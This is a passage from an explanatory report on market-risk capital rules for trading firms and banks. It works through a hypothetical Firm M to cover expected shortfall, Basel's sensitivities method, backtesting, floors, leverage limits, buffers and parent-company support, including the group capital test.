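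The trading-volume factor covers failures in a firm's systems and procedures. It matters most for a firm that trades heavily but closes its positions by evening. If Firm M did this every day, its position charge would disappear, but the $20m for trading volume would remain. Its requirement would then be $100m, a quarter of its fixed costs, because that would exceed the sum of its risk factors. The volume factor reacts slowly because the rules average daily trading over the previous nine months and leave out the latest three. For derivatives the rate is only 0.01%, but it applies to the contracts' full face value.

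For counterparty default, the firm estimates the cost of replacing a contract if the other side failed, adds an allowance for how much that cost could grow, and subtracts any collateral it holds. The 1.6% rate applies to banks, investment firms and governments. For most other counterparties, such as hedge funds, the rate is 8%, which would raise Firm M's charge from $3m to $14m.

The concentration factor applies when a firm's exposure to one company or group exceeds a quarter of its capital, which for Firm M is $325m. The charge on the excess starts at twice the normal rate and can reach nine times the normal rate for a very large exposure that lasts more than ten days. A firm using the margin method still needs the older standard calculation to work out this charge.

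### Expected shortfall and liquidity horizons

Value at risk marks where the worst 1% of outcomes begins but doesn't measure how bad those outcomes are. Basel's newer model method for banks uses expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst 2.5% of outcomes. The two measures are almost equal under a bell curve, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, but they diverge when a portfolio occasionally loses a great deal.

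Suppose Firm M's profits follow the bell curve over 1,000 trading days, except that its worst day is the $580m loss. The loss leaves its one-day value at risk at about $23m, because that figure depends on roughly the tenth-worst day. But it raises expected shortfall, the average of the 25 worst days, from $23m to about $45m. A requirement based on expected shortfall is therefore harder to satisfy with a strategy that earns small profits most of the time and rarely suffers a huge loss. However, expected shortfall needs good data on rare events, and a firm that has never had a $580m loss would still get an estimate of $23m.

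Basel also dropped the assumption that a bank can close every position in ten days. It now assigns each type of risk a liquidity horizon, the time a bank might need to sell or hedge a position in a stressed market. The horizon is 10 days for shares of large companies, 20 for shares of small companies, 60 for riskier corporate bonds, and 120 for some complex credit positions.

Firm M's stressed ten-day expected shortfall is about $148m. Applying Basel's minimum multiplier of 1.5 gives $222m if all the firm's shares are in large companies. If they were all in small companies, the longer horizon would raise the figure to $314m. Both figures are far below the $660m from the old model method, but banks must add separate charges for defaults and for risks with too little price data to model.

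### Basel's sensitivities method

Basel also rewrote the standard method that banks use when they have no approved model. The new method starts with sensitivities, which measure how much a position's value changes when a price or interest rate moves slightly. The bank multiplies each sensitivity by a risk weight that represents a severe market move, and then combines the results using correlations set by the regulator. For positions in one sector, the formula is:

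K = √( Σ WSᵢ² + Σ ρ × WSᵢ × WSⱼ )

WSᵢ is the risk-weighted size of position i, positive if long and negative if short, and ρ is the assumed correlation between two companies' share prices. The second sum runs over every ordered pair of different positions. The product of a long and a short position is negative, so hedges reduce the total, but not to zero, because ρ is less than one.

Suppose Firm M holds 40 different shares long and another 36 short, all in large consumer companies in advanced economies, and each position is worth $100m. The risk weight for these shares is 30%, so each position counts as $30m. The first sum is 76 × 30² = 68,400. With the standard correlation of 25%, the second sum is −13,500, and the square root of the total is $234m. The bank must repeat the calculation with correlations a quarter lower and a quarter higher, and use the highest result. For Firm M, the lower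 correlations give the highest charge, $241m, because they make the hedges less effective.

Without its short positions, Firm M would face a charge of $689m. This method therefore gives much more credit for hedging than the current standard method, and it doesn't require the firm to have its own model. It also adds a charge for the risk that a company defaults and another for unusual instruments whose risks the formula misses.

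The method's drawback is its complexity. Options need further calculations, and bonds need sensitivities to interest rates at many maturities and to each borrower's credit. EPTA thinks the method would deter new firms, though EPTA might support a simpler version. The FCA worries that tying capital to liquidity could push specialised firms out of the thinly traded markets where investors most need them.

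Basel lets banks with small or simple trading books keep the old standard method, but multiplies the charge for shares by 3.5. With that multiplier, Firm M's requirement would rise from $640m to $2,240m, well above its total capital. The FCA is unlikely to copy this option, since it sees no case for raising the minimum.

### The 2026 US proposal for banks

American regulators are close to adopting their own version of the Basel methods. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and a third bank regulator published the proposal in March 2026, after a backlash against a stricter 2023 draft. The proposed market-risk rule builds on Basel's review of trading books (Debevoise, 2026) and would cover only banks with significant trading activity (OCC, 2026). Independent trading firms like Firm M would stay under the SEC's net capital rule.

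The proposal would measure risk desk by desk. The standardised measure would be the default, and a bank could use its own model only for trading desks that had prior approval and passed quarterly tests (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). A bank could then model only the risks it understands well, and a supervisor could withdraw approval from one desk without disrupting the rest.

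This arrangement can raise capital requirements by separating a position from its hedge. Suppose one desk at Firm M held all the long positions and had an approved model, while another held all the short positions and had no approved model. Under the sensitivities method, the short positions alone would require $622m, compared with $241m for the whole portfolio. The long desk's modelled charge would be added to the $622m. A bank could therefore need more capital after getting a model approved for one desk. The PRA has proposed changes to the UK version to stop requirements rising when banks move to models gradually.

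The US proposal would increase risk-weighted assets for market risk by about 20%, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*. Regulators set a bank's required capital as a percentage of its total risk-weighted assets. Other parts of the package are more lenient, so the overall requirement for large Wall Street banks would fall by about 5%, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The 2023 draft would have raised it by as much as 20%.

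A larger charge under the default measure gives banks a stronger reason to seek approval for models. Wilkes (2026), in *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves*, reported that market-risk experts thought small differences between the US rules and others also increased the incentive to use models. That could put pressure on the UK to ease its conditions for models, because the same international banks trade in both places.

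The rules were still not final in early December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). In a lawsuit, the campaign group Better Markets accuses Bowman of secretly meeting the heads of large banks to manipulate the proposal. The Federal Reserve asked the court to dismiss the case because the rules were still pending (Perera 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). It is also unclear when banks would have to comply, because the March text set no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*).

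### The FCA's seven options

The FCA can choose more freely for trading firms because it is not required to apply Basel's bank rules to them. Most of its seven options adapt a method described above.

| Option | What would change | EPTA's view |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the standard method | Better recognition of hedges, or a discount for some firms | Supports, with lower percentages |
| Extend the margin method | Could cover uncleared contracts and some ordinary shares and bonds | Supports, without the multiplier |
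| Make internal models easier to use | Lighter standards, with safeguards against misuse | Supports as an optional extra |
| Adopt a net capital rule | Haircuts on liquid assets, perhaps with a leverage limit | Supports only with wider reform |
| Adopt the sensitivities method | More detailed calculation of price risk | Too complex unless simplified |
| Adapt the counterparty-default factor | Replacement cost plus possible future growth in exposure | Sees no clear advantage |
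| Charge by time needed to sell | Weight each position by its liquidity | Interesting, but data would be lacking |

The last option would address liquidity risk, which the current methods handle poorly, by having a firm estimate how long it needs to close each position without moving the price. Suppose Firm M can safely trade a tenth of a share's daily volume. It could sell $100m of a share that trades $500m a day in two days, but would need fifty days if the share traded only $20m a day. EPTA objects that this confuses liquidity with price risk, but the two are connected because a firm that needs fifty days to sell is exposed to price moves for much longer. A more serious problem is that trading volume can collapse in a crisis, so an estimate based on a normal month may be far too optimistic.

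EPTA suggests extending the margin method to uncleared contracts by using SIMM, a standard industry model that banks and trading firms already use to calculate the collateral they owe each other. ISDA, the derivatives trade body that owns SIMM, updates its settings twice a year. SIMM would recognise hedges across clearers and would cost a firm less than building its own model. For ordinary shares and bonds, the FCA suggests using the margin rate from a futures contract on the same instrument, if an active one exists.

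The FCA also asks whether firms that use models should face a further minimum, to guard against over-optimistic assumptions. EPTA says the existing floors for fixed costs and winding down are enough. But Firm M's loss on its bad day would be almost six times its $100m fixed-cost floor. If the FCA relies more on margin or internal models, there is a good case for a minimum tied to gross positions as well. Even a low rate of 5% would give Firm M a floor of $380m, which would not fall in a calm market.

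The FCA is also considering whether part of a firm's capital could be shorter-term, since a firm that can sell its positions within days may not need all its funding to be permanent. EPTA supports this and would also count unverified recent profits as capital. Either change would let a firm expand faster when trading is heavy, even if the exposure measure stayed the same. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA engagement paper on market risk capital requirements* gives 2027 as the expected date for the final policy statement.

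## Checking whether the risk figure can be trusted

A firm that calculates its capital requirement with its own model has a reason to report a low figure, because a lower requirement leaves more capital for trading or for its owners. A model also involves many choices, such as how many years of prices to use and what to assume about how closely two shares move together. Several options may be defensible, so a firm can choose the ones that produce a lower requirement and still follow the rules. Most of the evidence on how firms behave comes from banks, since no FCA-supervised trading firm has permission to use its own model.

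### Evidence that banks understate their risk

In January 2012 a JPMorgan office that invested the bank's spare deposits held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the chance that companies default. The office's value at risk pushed the whole bank over its internal limit of $125m. The bank raised the limit temporarily, and at the end of the month it gave the office a new value-at-risk model, which immediately cut the office's reported figure from $132m to $66m. According to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the portfolio grew from $51bn to $157bn by face value in the first quarter. The portfolio, whose main trader the press named the London Whale, eventually lost at least $6.2bn.

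At least part of the fall in the risk figure came from a spreadsheet error. JPMorgan's review found that the spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which roughly halved the estimated volatility. The bank had approved the model while the office was over its limit, so people there had little reason to look for an error that lowered the figure. The Senate report also describes a separate measure, used for capital requirements, which in February put the possible loss over a year at $6.3bn. A risk manager in the office dismissed that result as "garbage".

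*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined whether such behaviour was common, using data on large banks in the US, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. It counted exceptions, which are days when a bank lost more than its reported value at risk. With a 99% measure, exceptions should occur on one day in a hundred, or 0.63 times a quarter, however risky the bank is. Banks averaged only 0.09 exceptions a quarter in 2002–2006 but 1.52 in 2007–2009, so the models overstated risk in calm years and understated it in the crisis. The average across all 497 quarterly observations was 0.54, which is close enough to the expected rate to make the models look accurate if the periods are not examined separately.

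The crisis alone might explain that pattern, so the researchers compared each bank with itself over time and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, an increase of about twice the overall average number of exceptions. Reported value at risk also responded less to recent market volatility when equity was low, which suggests that banks used their freedom in estimating volatility to reduce the capital they had to hold.

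Begley and colleagues also used a threshold in the rules. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year faces no penalty, while one with five faces closer scrutiny and usually a higher requirement. A bank just above the threshold already faces much of that penalty, so it has less to lose from further exceptions. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. Some of that gap could come from market turbulence that pushed a bank over the threshold and then continued. Turbulence is less able to explain the link between low equity and later exceptions, because other banks faced the same markets. The study can't prove intent at any one bank, but it gives supervisors good reason to be most suspicious of a bank's model when the bank is short of capital.

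### How much freedom a model allows

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) measured this freedom by asking 17 banks in nine countries to model the same invented portfolios in June 2013. For the broadest portfolio, the implied capital requirement ranged from €6.3m to €19.7m. Supervisors apply different multipliers to different banks, but the range stayed the same when the Committee set every multiplier to three.

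Much of the variation came from how many years of data the banks used and how they combined market-wide risk with the risk of individual companies. When the Committee removed differences in the data period and two other calculation choices, the variation in value at risk fell by about a third. Banks also disagreed about how far the positions offset each other. In the broadest portfolio, combining the positions reduced value at risk by 60% at one bank and by 87% at another, so the share of the separate risks that remained was about three times as large at the first bank.

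Models that supervisors have approved can produce figures as far apart as €6.3m and €19.7m, so approval alone is weak evidence that a requirement is high enough. These results don't show that the lowest figures were dishonest, however. The Basel Committee didn't try to decide which models were right, and it regards some variety as healthy because banks with identical models might all sell at once. The portfolios were also small compared with real trading books.

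Banks now agree more closely, at least on ordinary value at risk. The European Banking Authority (EBA) runs a similar exercise every year. It ranks the banks' figures, takes the gap between the figure a quarter of the way up and the one three-quarters of the way up, and divides that gap by the sum of the two. *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks and reports a result of 14% for value at risk, down from 27% in 2021. For the implied capital requirement the result is about 21%, which means the higher of the two banks would typically need about 50% more capital than the lower one for the same positions.

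### Comparing forecasts with losses

The main check on a model is backtesting, which compares its forecasts with the firm's actual gains and losses. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires banks to count exceptions, which are days when losses exceed the forecast value at risk, over the latest 250 trading days. Firm M's model puts its one-day value at risk at $23.3m. If the model is accurate, it should produce two or three exceptions over 250 days.

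The bank must count exceptions in two ways. One count uses actual profits and losses, including those from trading during the day. The other uses the hypothetical result of holding the previous evening's positions unchanged. Suppose Firm M's positions lose $26m overnight, but it earns $5m the next day from the gap between its buying and selling prices. Its actual loss is $21m, so the day is an exception only in the hypothetical count. For a firm that closes its positions every evening, only the actual count is useful, because the hypothetical result is always close to zero.

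The higher of the two counts sets the multiplier. Suppose Firm M has four exceptions on the actual count and seven on the hypothetical one. Under Basel's newer model method, its stressed ten-day expected shortfall is about $148m, and seven exceptions raise its capital requirement from $222m to $271m.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Firm M's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1.50 | $222m |
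| 5 | 1.70 | $251m |
| 6 | 1.76 | $260m |
| 7 | 1.83 | $271m |
| 8 | 1.88 | $278m |
| 9 | 1.92 | $284m |
| 10 or more | 2.00 | $296m |

At ten exceptions, the supervisor may also withdraw permission to use the model.

The Basel Committee's *Application guidance* acknowledges that this test has limited power to separate good models from bad ones. If Firm M's model is accurate and its exceptions are independent of each other, it has an 11% chance of five or more exceptions in a year. If Firm M understates its volatility by 12%, it would average five exceptions a year, but it would have a 44% chance of four or fewer, which bring no penalty. A much larger understatement is easier to catch because it produces many more exceptions, about 30 a year if Firm M reported half its true volatility.

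The penalty is also mild. Five exceptions raise the multiplier by 13%, which roughly cancels a 12% understatement. Firm M would then hold about as much capital as an honest estimate would have required, and it would keep what it had saved before the supervisor caught it. A firm short of capital this quarter might well understate its risk on those terms, which fits what Begley and colleagues found.

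Counting exceptions also ignores their size. Firm M's $580m loss would count as one exception, the same as a loss of $24m. The firm could lose more than half its equity in a day and still incur no penalty for the year.

Another weakness is that the test checks everyday value at risk, while the newer Basel requirement depends on losses under stress. Firm M could forecast losses on ordinary days accurately and still choose a stress period that is too mild. The EBA found that banks' stressed value-at-risk figures varied about twice as much as their ordinary ones, partly because banks had chosen different stress periods.

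Even so, a supervisor can use 250 backtesting results a year to challenge a trading firm's risk figure, far more than anyone could collect on rare accidents at an AI developer.

### Approving models desk by desk

Testing the whole bank can hide a poor model on one desk behind good ones elsewhere, so the Basel Committee also requires a test of each trading desk. A desk must switch to the standard method if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. These limits are generous enough that a desk that understated its volatility by nearly 30% would still pass about half the time, although its exceptions could raise the multiplier for the whole bank.

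The desk must pass a second test, called profit and loss attribution. Banks often use a simplified model for risk and a more detailed one for pricing their positions. The test compares the daily profits the two models produce over 250 days. The desk passes comfortably if the correlation between their rankings is above 0.80 and the two sets of profits have similar distributions. It can no longer use its risk model if the correlation falls below 0.70 or the distributions differ too much. The test can expose a risk model that leaves out, say, the gap between two interest rates. A well-hedged desk can also do badly, because when profits are small, minor pricing differences can change the rankings.

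The proposed US rules for banks would use both tests. According to Mondaq, a desk that failed backtesting would have to stop using its model as soon as regulators completed their quarterly review, while a desk with a borderline attribution result could keep using its model with a capital add-on.

Suddenly losing permission to use a model can be expensive, because the desk's positions no longer offset those of desks that still use models. A desk is also most likely to fail the tests in a volatile year, when the firm can least afford a higher capital requirement.

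### A floor under the model

A floor limits how much a firm can lower its capital requirement by using a model. Under the final Basel III rules, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the total calculated with the standard methods. Even banks with approved models therefore have to calculate the standard figure, as Management Solutions' *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* also notes.

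Under the sensitivities method, Firm M needs $241m before the separate charge for defaults. A floor of 72.5% of that amount would be $175m, which is below the modelled figure of $222m, so the modelled figure would stand. If Firm M halved its volatility estimate, the model would produce $111m, but the floor would keep the requirement at $175m. The firm could understate its risk by about a fifth before the floor had any effect.

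The Basel floor applies to a bank's total risk figure, including its loans. A bank with cautious figures for its loans can therefore report a trading-book figure well below 72.5% of what the standardised approach gives. A trading firm has no loans to offset a low trading figure, so the same floor would limit that figure more directly.

A floor's usefulness depends on the standard method used to calculate it. If the FCA based a floor on its present standard method, Firm M's floor would be $464m, because that method gives no credit for hedges within a market. The firm would then have little reason to build an accurate model. The standard method must also be independent of the firm's own estimates. In the 2013 exercise, the Basel Committee examined a floor for complex credit positions. That floor relied on the banks' own estimates of default risk, and the figures used to set it varied more between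 banks than those from the models it was supposed to restrain.

### Leverage limits and government bonds

The UK also sets a leverage limit. Its major banks must hold capital of at least 3.25% of their total exposures, plus buffers, with central bank deposits excluded from the exposures. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) values the limit because it still works when the risk weights are wrong. In July 2026, the FPC's *Financial Stability in Focus* noted that average UK risk weights had fallen over the past decade. Some of the fall reflected safer lending, but banks had also expanded complex and opaque lending, where errors in measuring risk are more likely.

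The drawback of ignoring risk is clearest for government bonds. The firm described earlier, with $24bn of three-month government bonds, would need $780m of capital under a 3.25% leverage limit, 13 times what it would lose if interest rates rose by one percentage point. If dealing in the bonds earned 0.05% of their value a year, the profit would be $12m, or 1.5% of that capital. Owners who wanted a 10% return would tell the firm to use the capital for something else. When the leverage limit determines how much capital a firm needs, it can also encourage risk-taking, because the firm can replace the bonds with shares of the same value without needing more capital.

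This matters most when investors rush to sell. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, funds and foreign governments sold US government bonds (Treasuries) to raise cash. The ten-year yield rose from about 0.5% to 1.2% in nine days, although investors usually buy Treasuries in a crisis. Dealers already held large inventories and struggled to take more. The Federal Reserve bought over $1 trillion of Treasuries within about a month, and on 1 April it temporarily excluded Treasuries and deposits at the central bank from the leverage calculation for large bank groups.

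*Dealer Capacity and U.S. Treasury Market Functionality* (Duffie, Fleming, Keane and colleagues, 2023) found that volatility explained most of the variation in how easily Treasuries traded. But when dealers' balance sheets were heavily used, as in March 2020, trading became much harder than volatility alone would predict. This is good evidence that dealers' capacity ran short, but weaker evidence that the leverage limit caused the shortage, because dealers also have their own risk limits, which tighten in volatile markets. The temporary exemption from the leverage limit doesn't settle the question either, because trading conditions had begun to improve before it started.

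In November 2025, US regulators permanently eased the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio, the stricter limit for the largest banks. The old rule required capital of at least 5% of exposures for the group and 6% for its main banking subsidiaries. The regulators replaced the fixed buffers in those figures with smaller ones based on each group's importance to the financial system. They estimated that required capital would fall by less than 2% for the groups but by more than a quarter for the subsidiaries. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who opposed the change, expected banks to pay capital out to shareholders or use it for more profitable activities before they dealt in many more Treasuries. The estimates weaken his argument at group level, because other rules would keep most of the capital inside the group.

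The UK is also reconsidering its leverage limit, particularly the buffers on top of the 3.25% minimum. It sets these at 35% of the corresponding risk-based buffers, including one that varies with the financial cycle. The international standard has only one leverage buffer, for the largest global banks. When the FPC decided in 2019 to raise the normal level of the cyclical buffer from 1% to 2% of risk-weighted assets, the matching leverage buffer also doubled, from 0.35% to 0.7% of exposures. The FPC now wants to target the leverage buffers better, while keeping some that banks can use to support trading in sterling markets under stress.

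Similar costs could arise if the FCA added a leverage limit for trading firms. The limit would guard against errors in firms' models, but a flat rate would burden firms that deal in UK government bonds the most. A lower rate for short-dated government bonds would reduce that problem, but the limit would then depend partly on the supervisor's estimate of risk.

### Requirements that rise in a crisis

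Economists call a requirement procyclical if it rises in bad times and so makes them worse. The model method in the current UK rules has this problem. Firm M's requirement is about $660m when its daily profit typically varies by $10m. If that variation doubles, the requirement rises to about $880m, even if the firm buys nothing.

Suppose Firm M also loses $400m. Its remaining equity can then support a requirement of only $800m under the UK rules on the mix of capital. Unless it raises new capital, it must close about a tenth of its positions, or roughly $700m. If it has also had seven exceptions, the current rules raise the multiplier from 3 to 3.65 and the requirement to about $1,080m. It must then close about a quarter of its positions, nearly $2bn. Trades on that scale add to market volatility, which raises other firms' requirements too.

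JPMorgan's multiplier rose in 2025 after US tariffs unsettled markets and the bank recorded more exceptions. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* reports that the increase was automatic, based on the number of exceptions, and that bankers blamed volatility rather than the model. They may be right, because exceptions tend to cluster in turbulent weeks, while the test treats each day as independent. But a model that fails whenever markets become turbulent is a poor basis for setting capital. The European Central Bank faced the same problem in April 2020 and temporarily lowered another part of the multiplier to offset new exceptions.

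Basel's newer method reduces the problem by always measuring risk under stressed conditions. Firm M's $222m is already based on daily profit varying by $20m, so if the actual variation doubles from $10m, the figure stays the same unless exceptions raise the multiplier. But the firm holds more capital in calm years than its current risk would suggest. Fixed haircuts and leverage limits don't become stricter as volatility rises either, but a firm that has lost money may still have to sell assets to meet them.

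### Buffers that firms can draw down

A buffer is capital above a bank's minimum requirement, which the bank may use to absorb losses without breaching that minimum. Supervisors can also release some buffers in a crisis, lowering the total capital that banks need. In March 2020, for example, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee cut the UK's countercyclical buffer from 1% of risk-weighted assets to zero.

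Suppose Firm M had to hold a $220m buffer on top of its $660m minimum in calm times, or $880m in total. If volatility then doubled the variation in its profits, its minimum would rise to about $880m. The supervisor could release the buffer to keep the total unchanged, so the new estimate would not force the firm to sell. But after a $400m loss, the firm would still have to sell or raise capital.

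Banks are often reluctant to use buffers that supervisors have not released. Using one can trigger automatic limits on dividends and bonuses, investors may see it as a sign of weakness, and the bank may expect to have to rebuild the buffer quickly. It may therefore cut lending or trading to protect capital that the rules allow it to use. The FPC wants to move towards a single buffer that supervisors can release in a crisis and that banks can use without automatic limits on payouts. As a first step, the PRA plans to make an existing buffer for important domestic banks releasable. The FPC also accepts that rebuilding may take several years.

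The UK regime for trading firms has no general buffer of this kind. A buffer that can be released only by a committee's decision might help trading firms less than banks, because trading firms' positions and margin calls can change within hours. Supervisors could instead release part of a trading firm's buffer automatically when market volatility passed a set level. They would have to measure volatility across the whole market, since a firm should not gain capital relief because its own positions had become riskier.

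## Making the parent company stand behind the firm

A trading firm can measure its risk accurately, hold enough capital and still be in danger because of its parent company. Firm M's parent supplied all of its capital, $1,000m by buying shares and $300m as a subordinated loan. If the parent had only $900m of its own money and borrowed the other $400m from a bank, Firm M's accounts would look the same. But after a $580m loss at Firm M, the parent's investment would be worth $720m, and the parent would still owe the bank $400m. If the parent has no other business, it can repay the bank only with money from Firm M, which needs that money to rebuild its own capital. Regulators call this double leverage, because the parent borrows to buy the subsidiary's shares and the subsidiary then uses that money as capital to support its own borrowing.

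A parent can also take money out of the firm. In early 1990 the holding company of Drexel Burnham Lambert, which had dominated the market for high-risk corporate bonds, could no longer renew its short-term debts. Within about three weeks it borrowed more than $200m from its US brokerage without telling regulators. The brokerage was solvent, but it had to close after the parent filed for bankruptcy.

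The third danger comes from affiliates, the other companies that the parent owns. Firm M might have guaranteed an affiliate's debts, as in the earlier example of positions moved abroad. Even without a guarantee, lenders may stop lending to Firm M when an affiliate fails. The SEC noted this risk in *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers That Are Part of Consolidated Supervised Entities* (2004) and warned that a group's managers might divert capital from a broker to a struggling affiliate. Even a legal transfer can make the broker more likely to fail in a volatile market.

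### What a parent's support is worth

Supervisors and creditors accept several forms of parent support. The table lists them roughly from the least binding to the most.

| Form of support | What the parent does | Who can enforce it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort letter | States that it intends to support the firm | Usually nobody | The parent changes its mind |
| Keepwell agreement | Promises to keep the firm solvent or able to pay | The firm or its liquidator, and lenders if the contract includes them | The parent is insolvent, or cannot get permission to send money |
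| Letter of undertaking (Singapore) | Promises support in terms the supervisor accepts | The supervisor, mainly through the firm's licence | The parent would rather lose the licence than pay |
| Guarantee | Promises to pay the firm's debts if the firm does not | The creditors it covers | The parent is insolvent or pays too late |
| Eligible undertaking (Australia) | Promises a fixed sum whenever the firm demands it | The firm or its liquidator | The parent is insolvent |
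| Secured support agreement | Promises support and pledges assets to back it | The subsidiaries, as secured creditors | The pledged assets are worth too little |
| Subordinated loan | Lends the money in advance | Nobody needs to, until the loan falls due | Losses exceed the firm's equity and the loan |
| Loss-absorbing debt | Lends in advance and accepts that the debt may become shares | The authority that handles failing firms | Losses are too large, or the firm needs cash |

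A comfort letter may not oblige a parent company to pay its subsidiary's debts, as an English case shows. In the 1980s the bank Kleinwort Benson agreed to lend up to £10m to a metal-trading company in London. The company's Malaysian parent refused to guarantee the loan and instead wrote that its policy was to ensure that the company could always meet its liabilities to the bank. The tin market collapsed in 1985, the company went into liquidation, and the parent declined to pay. In 1989 the Court of Appeal held that the letter was a statement of the parent's policy at the time, not a promise about the future.

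A keepwell agreement is a contract that usually commits the parent to support the firm rather than to pay the firm's lenders. Chinese companies have often used keepwells to back bonds sold by their foreign subsidiaries, partly because a full guarantee needed more official approval. When Peking University Founder Group entered a court-supervised reorganisation in 2020, its administrators refused to recognise claims based on keepwells behind about $1.7bn of bonds. The subsidiaries' liquidators had to go to court in Hong Kong.

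Singapore ties the parent's promise to the firm's licence. Under its *Guidelines on Criteria for the Grant of a Capital Markets Services Licence*, the Monetary Authority of Singapore may require an applicant to obtain a letter of responsibility or a letter of undertaking from its parent, in a form satisfactory to the Authority. Because the requirement applies to the applicant, the Authority can act against the local firm even if the parent is abroad, although the threat of withdrawing the licence is weak if the firm is already failing.

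A guarantee gives a subsidiary's creditors a direct claim on the parent, but that claim normally ranks equally with the parent's other ordinary debts. Lehman Brothers' holding company had guaranteed many of its subsidiaries' derivatives. After it filed for bankruptcy in September 2008, creditors waited years to recover part of what it owed them. The filing also gave counterparties the right to end contracts with subsidiaries that had not yet missed a payment. A guarantee can therefore spread a parent's failure to a subsidiary that might otherwise survive.

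Australia's securities regulator sets stricter terms for promises that count towards a licensed firm's financial resources. The obligation must be unqualified and last until the regulator agrees in writing to cancel it, even if the firm stops doing business. The provider must be a type of institution that the regulator accepts, such as a bank, or one that it has specifically approved, so an ordinary parent company would need that approval for its promise to count.

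All these promises are weakest when the subsidiary is most of what the parent owns. If Firm M lost $1,500m, its creditors would be $200m short. The parent in the example would have lost its whole investment and would still owe its bank $400m, so its guarantee would be almost worthless. A guarantee from an AI developer's investors would have the same weakness if most of their wealth were shares in that developer.

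Large US banks use secured support agreements to make sure that money is available to their subsidiaries. They adopted these agreements in the late 2010s as part of their resolution plans, which describe how the bank could fail without a public rescue. The parent moves most of its spare cash and securities to a separate funding company, which must support the main subsidiaries when their capital or liquidity falls to set levels. The subsidiaries hold a legal claim on the funding company's assets. Without that claim, the parent's other creditors might ask a bankruptcy court to reverse any last-minute payment to a subsidiary. None of these banks has failed since, so nobody knows how well the agreements would hold up in court.

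With either kind of loan, the subsidiary already has the money, but the difference between them matters after a large loss. On its bad day Firm M's equity falls to $420m, which under the UK limits on the mix of capital can support a requirement of only $560m. If its requirement stayed at $663m, Firm M would be in breach even though its equity and the $300m loan total $720m. If an authority could turn the loan into shares, all $720m would be equity and Firm M would meet the requirement again. It would not gain any cash, though, so it would still need another source of money for a margin call that afternoon.

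### The group capital test

The UK's group capital test is aimed at double leverage. Under the FCA Handbook's *MIFIDPRU 2.6 The group capital test* (2021), a parent must have enough capital of its own to cover the full book value of its shares in the group's financial companies, its subordinated loans to them, and its guarantees and similar commitments in their favour. If Firm M's parent has also given a $400m guarantee, the calculation is:

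- shares in Firm M: $1,000m
- subordinated loan to Firm M: $300m
- guarantee: $400m
- capital the parent needs: $1,700m

With $900m of its own capital, the parent falls $800m short of the requirement. Half of the shortfall comes from the money it borrowed to invest in Firm M, and half from the guarantee, which no capital backs.

The test leaves out the usual deduction for long-term stakes in other financial firms, because otherwise the parent would subtract its $1,000m shareholding from its capital and then have to cover the shareholding again.

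The quality of the parent's capital also has to match what it has put into the subsidiary. The FCA Handbook's *MIFIDPRU 3.7A Composition of capital for parent undertakings subject to the group capital test* (2026) requires the parent's top-tier capital to cover both its shares in the subsidiary and its guarantees. Firm M's parent would need $1,400m of such capital, and only the remaining $300m could be subordinated loans from outside investors. Without this rule, the parent could borrow $1,000m through subordinated loans and invest the money in Firm M as equity.

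The test applies to each parent in a chain, because a group can borrow at any level. Suppose a top company uses $300m of its own money to buy shares in a middle company, which borrows $700m and buys $1,000m of shares in Firm M. The top company passes, because its $300m covers its $300m investment. The middle company fails by $700m. If the middle company is foreign, the FCA Handbook requires the UK parent above it either to ensure that the foreign company has enough capital or to hold enough itself to cover both companies' investments.

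UK rules are harder to apply to a foreign company at the top of the group. According to AIMA, the trade body for hedge funds, the FCA has said that its group rules place no direct obligations on non-UK companies and that it did not intend to include non-UK companies above the UK parent. If an American company owns Firm M directly, the UK test does not apply to that company, however much it has borrowed. Several of the largest trading groups have American owners, so the test may miss some of the most important cases. The group-wide supervision that AFME has called for faces the same obstacle.

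The EU version, in *Article 8 The group capital test* of the Investment Firms Regulation, is open only to groups with a sufficiently simple structure that pose no significant risk to clients or markets. It also lets a supervisor accept a lower amount, as long as the parent's capital covers its subsidiaries' own requirements plus its guarantees. Firm M's parent would then need $663m plus $400m, or $1,063m, and would fall only $163m short. Without the guarantee it would need $663m and pass, even though $400m of Firm M's capital came from a bank loan. In October 2025 the EBA (2025) and the EU's markets regulator advised against major changes to the rules for investment firms, so the option will probably remain.

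The test may lead parents to offer weaker promises instead of guarantees. Each dollar that a parent guarantees raises its own requirement by a dollar, which it must meet with its best capital. A comfort letter that nobody can enforce probably creates no liability and so adds nothing to the requirement. The rule is still right to demand capital behind a guarantee, but it measures capital rather than cash, so the $400m behind the guarantee could be tied up in assets that would take a year to sell.

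### Supervising the whole group

The FCA Handbook's *MIFIDPRU 2.5 Prudential consolidation* (2021) requires UK groups to use consolidation unless they have permission to use the group capital test. Consolidation treats the parent and its financial subsidiaries as one company and ignores what they owe each other. Firm M's parent would count only its own $900m, because the $1,300m in Firm M is partly the same money and partly the bank's. If the group had no other risks, its requirement would be Firm M's $663m, so the group would pass.

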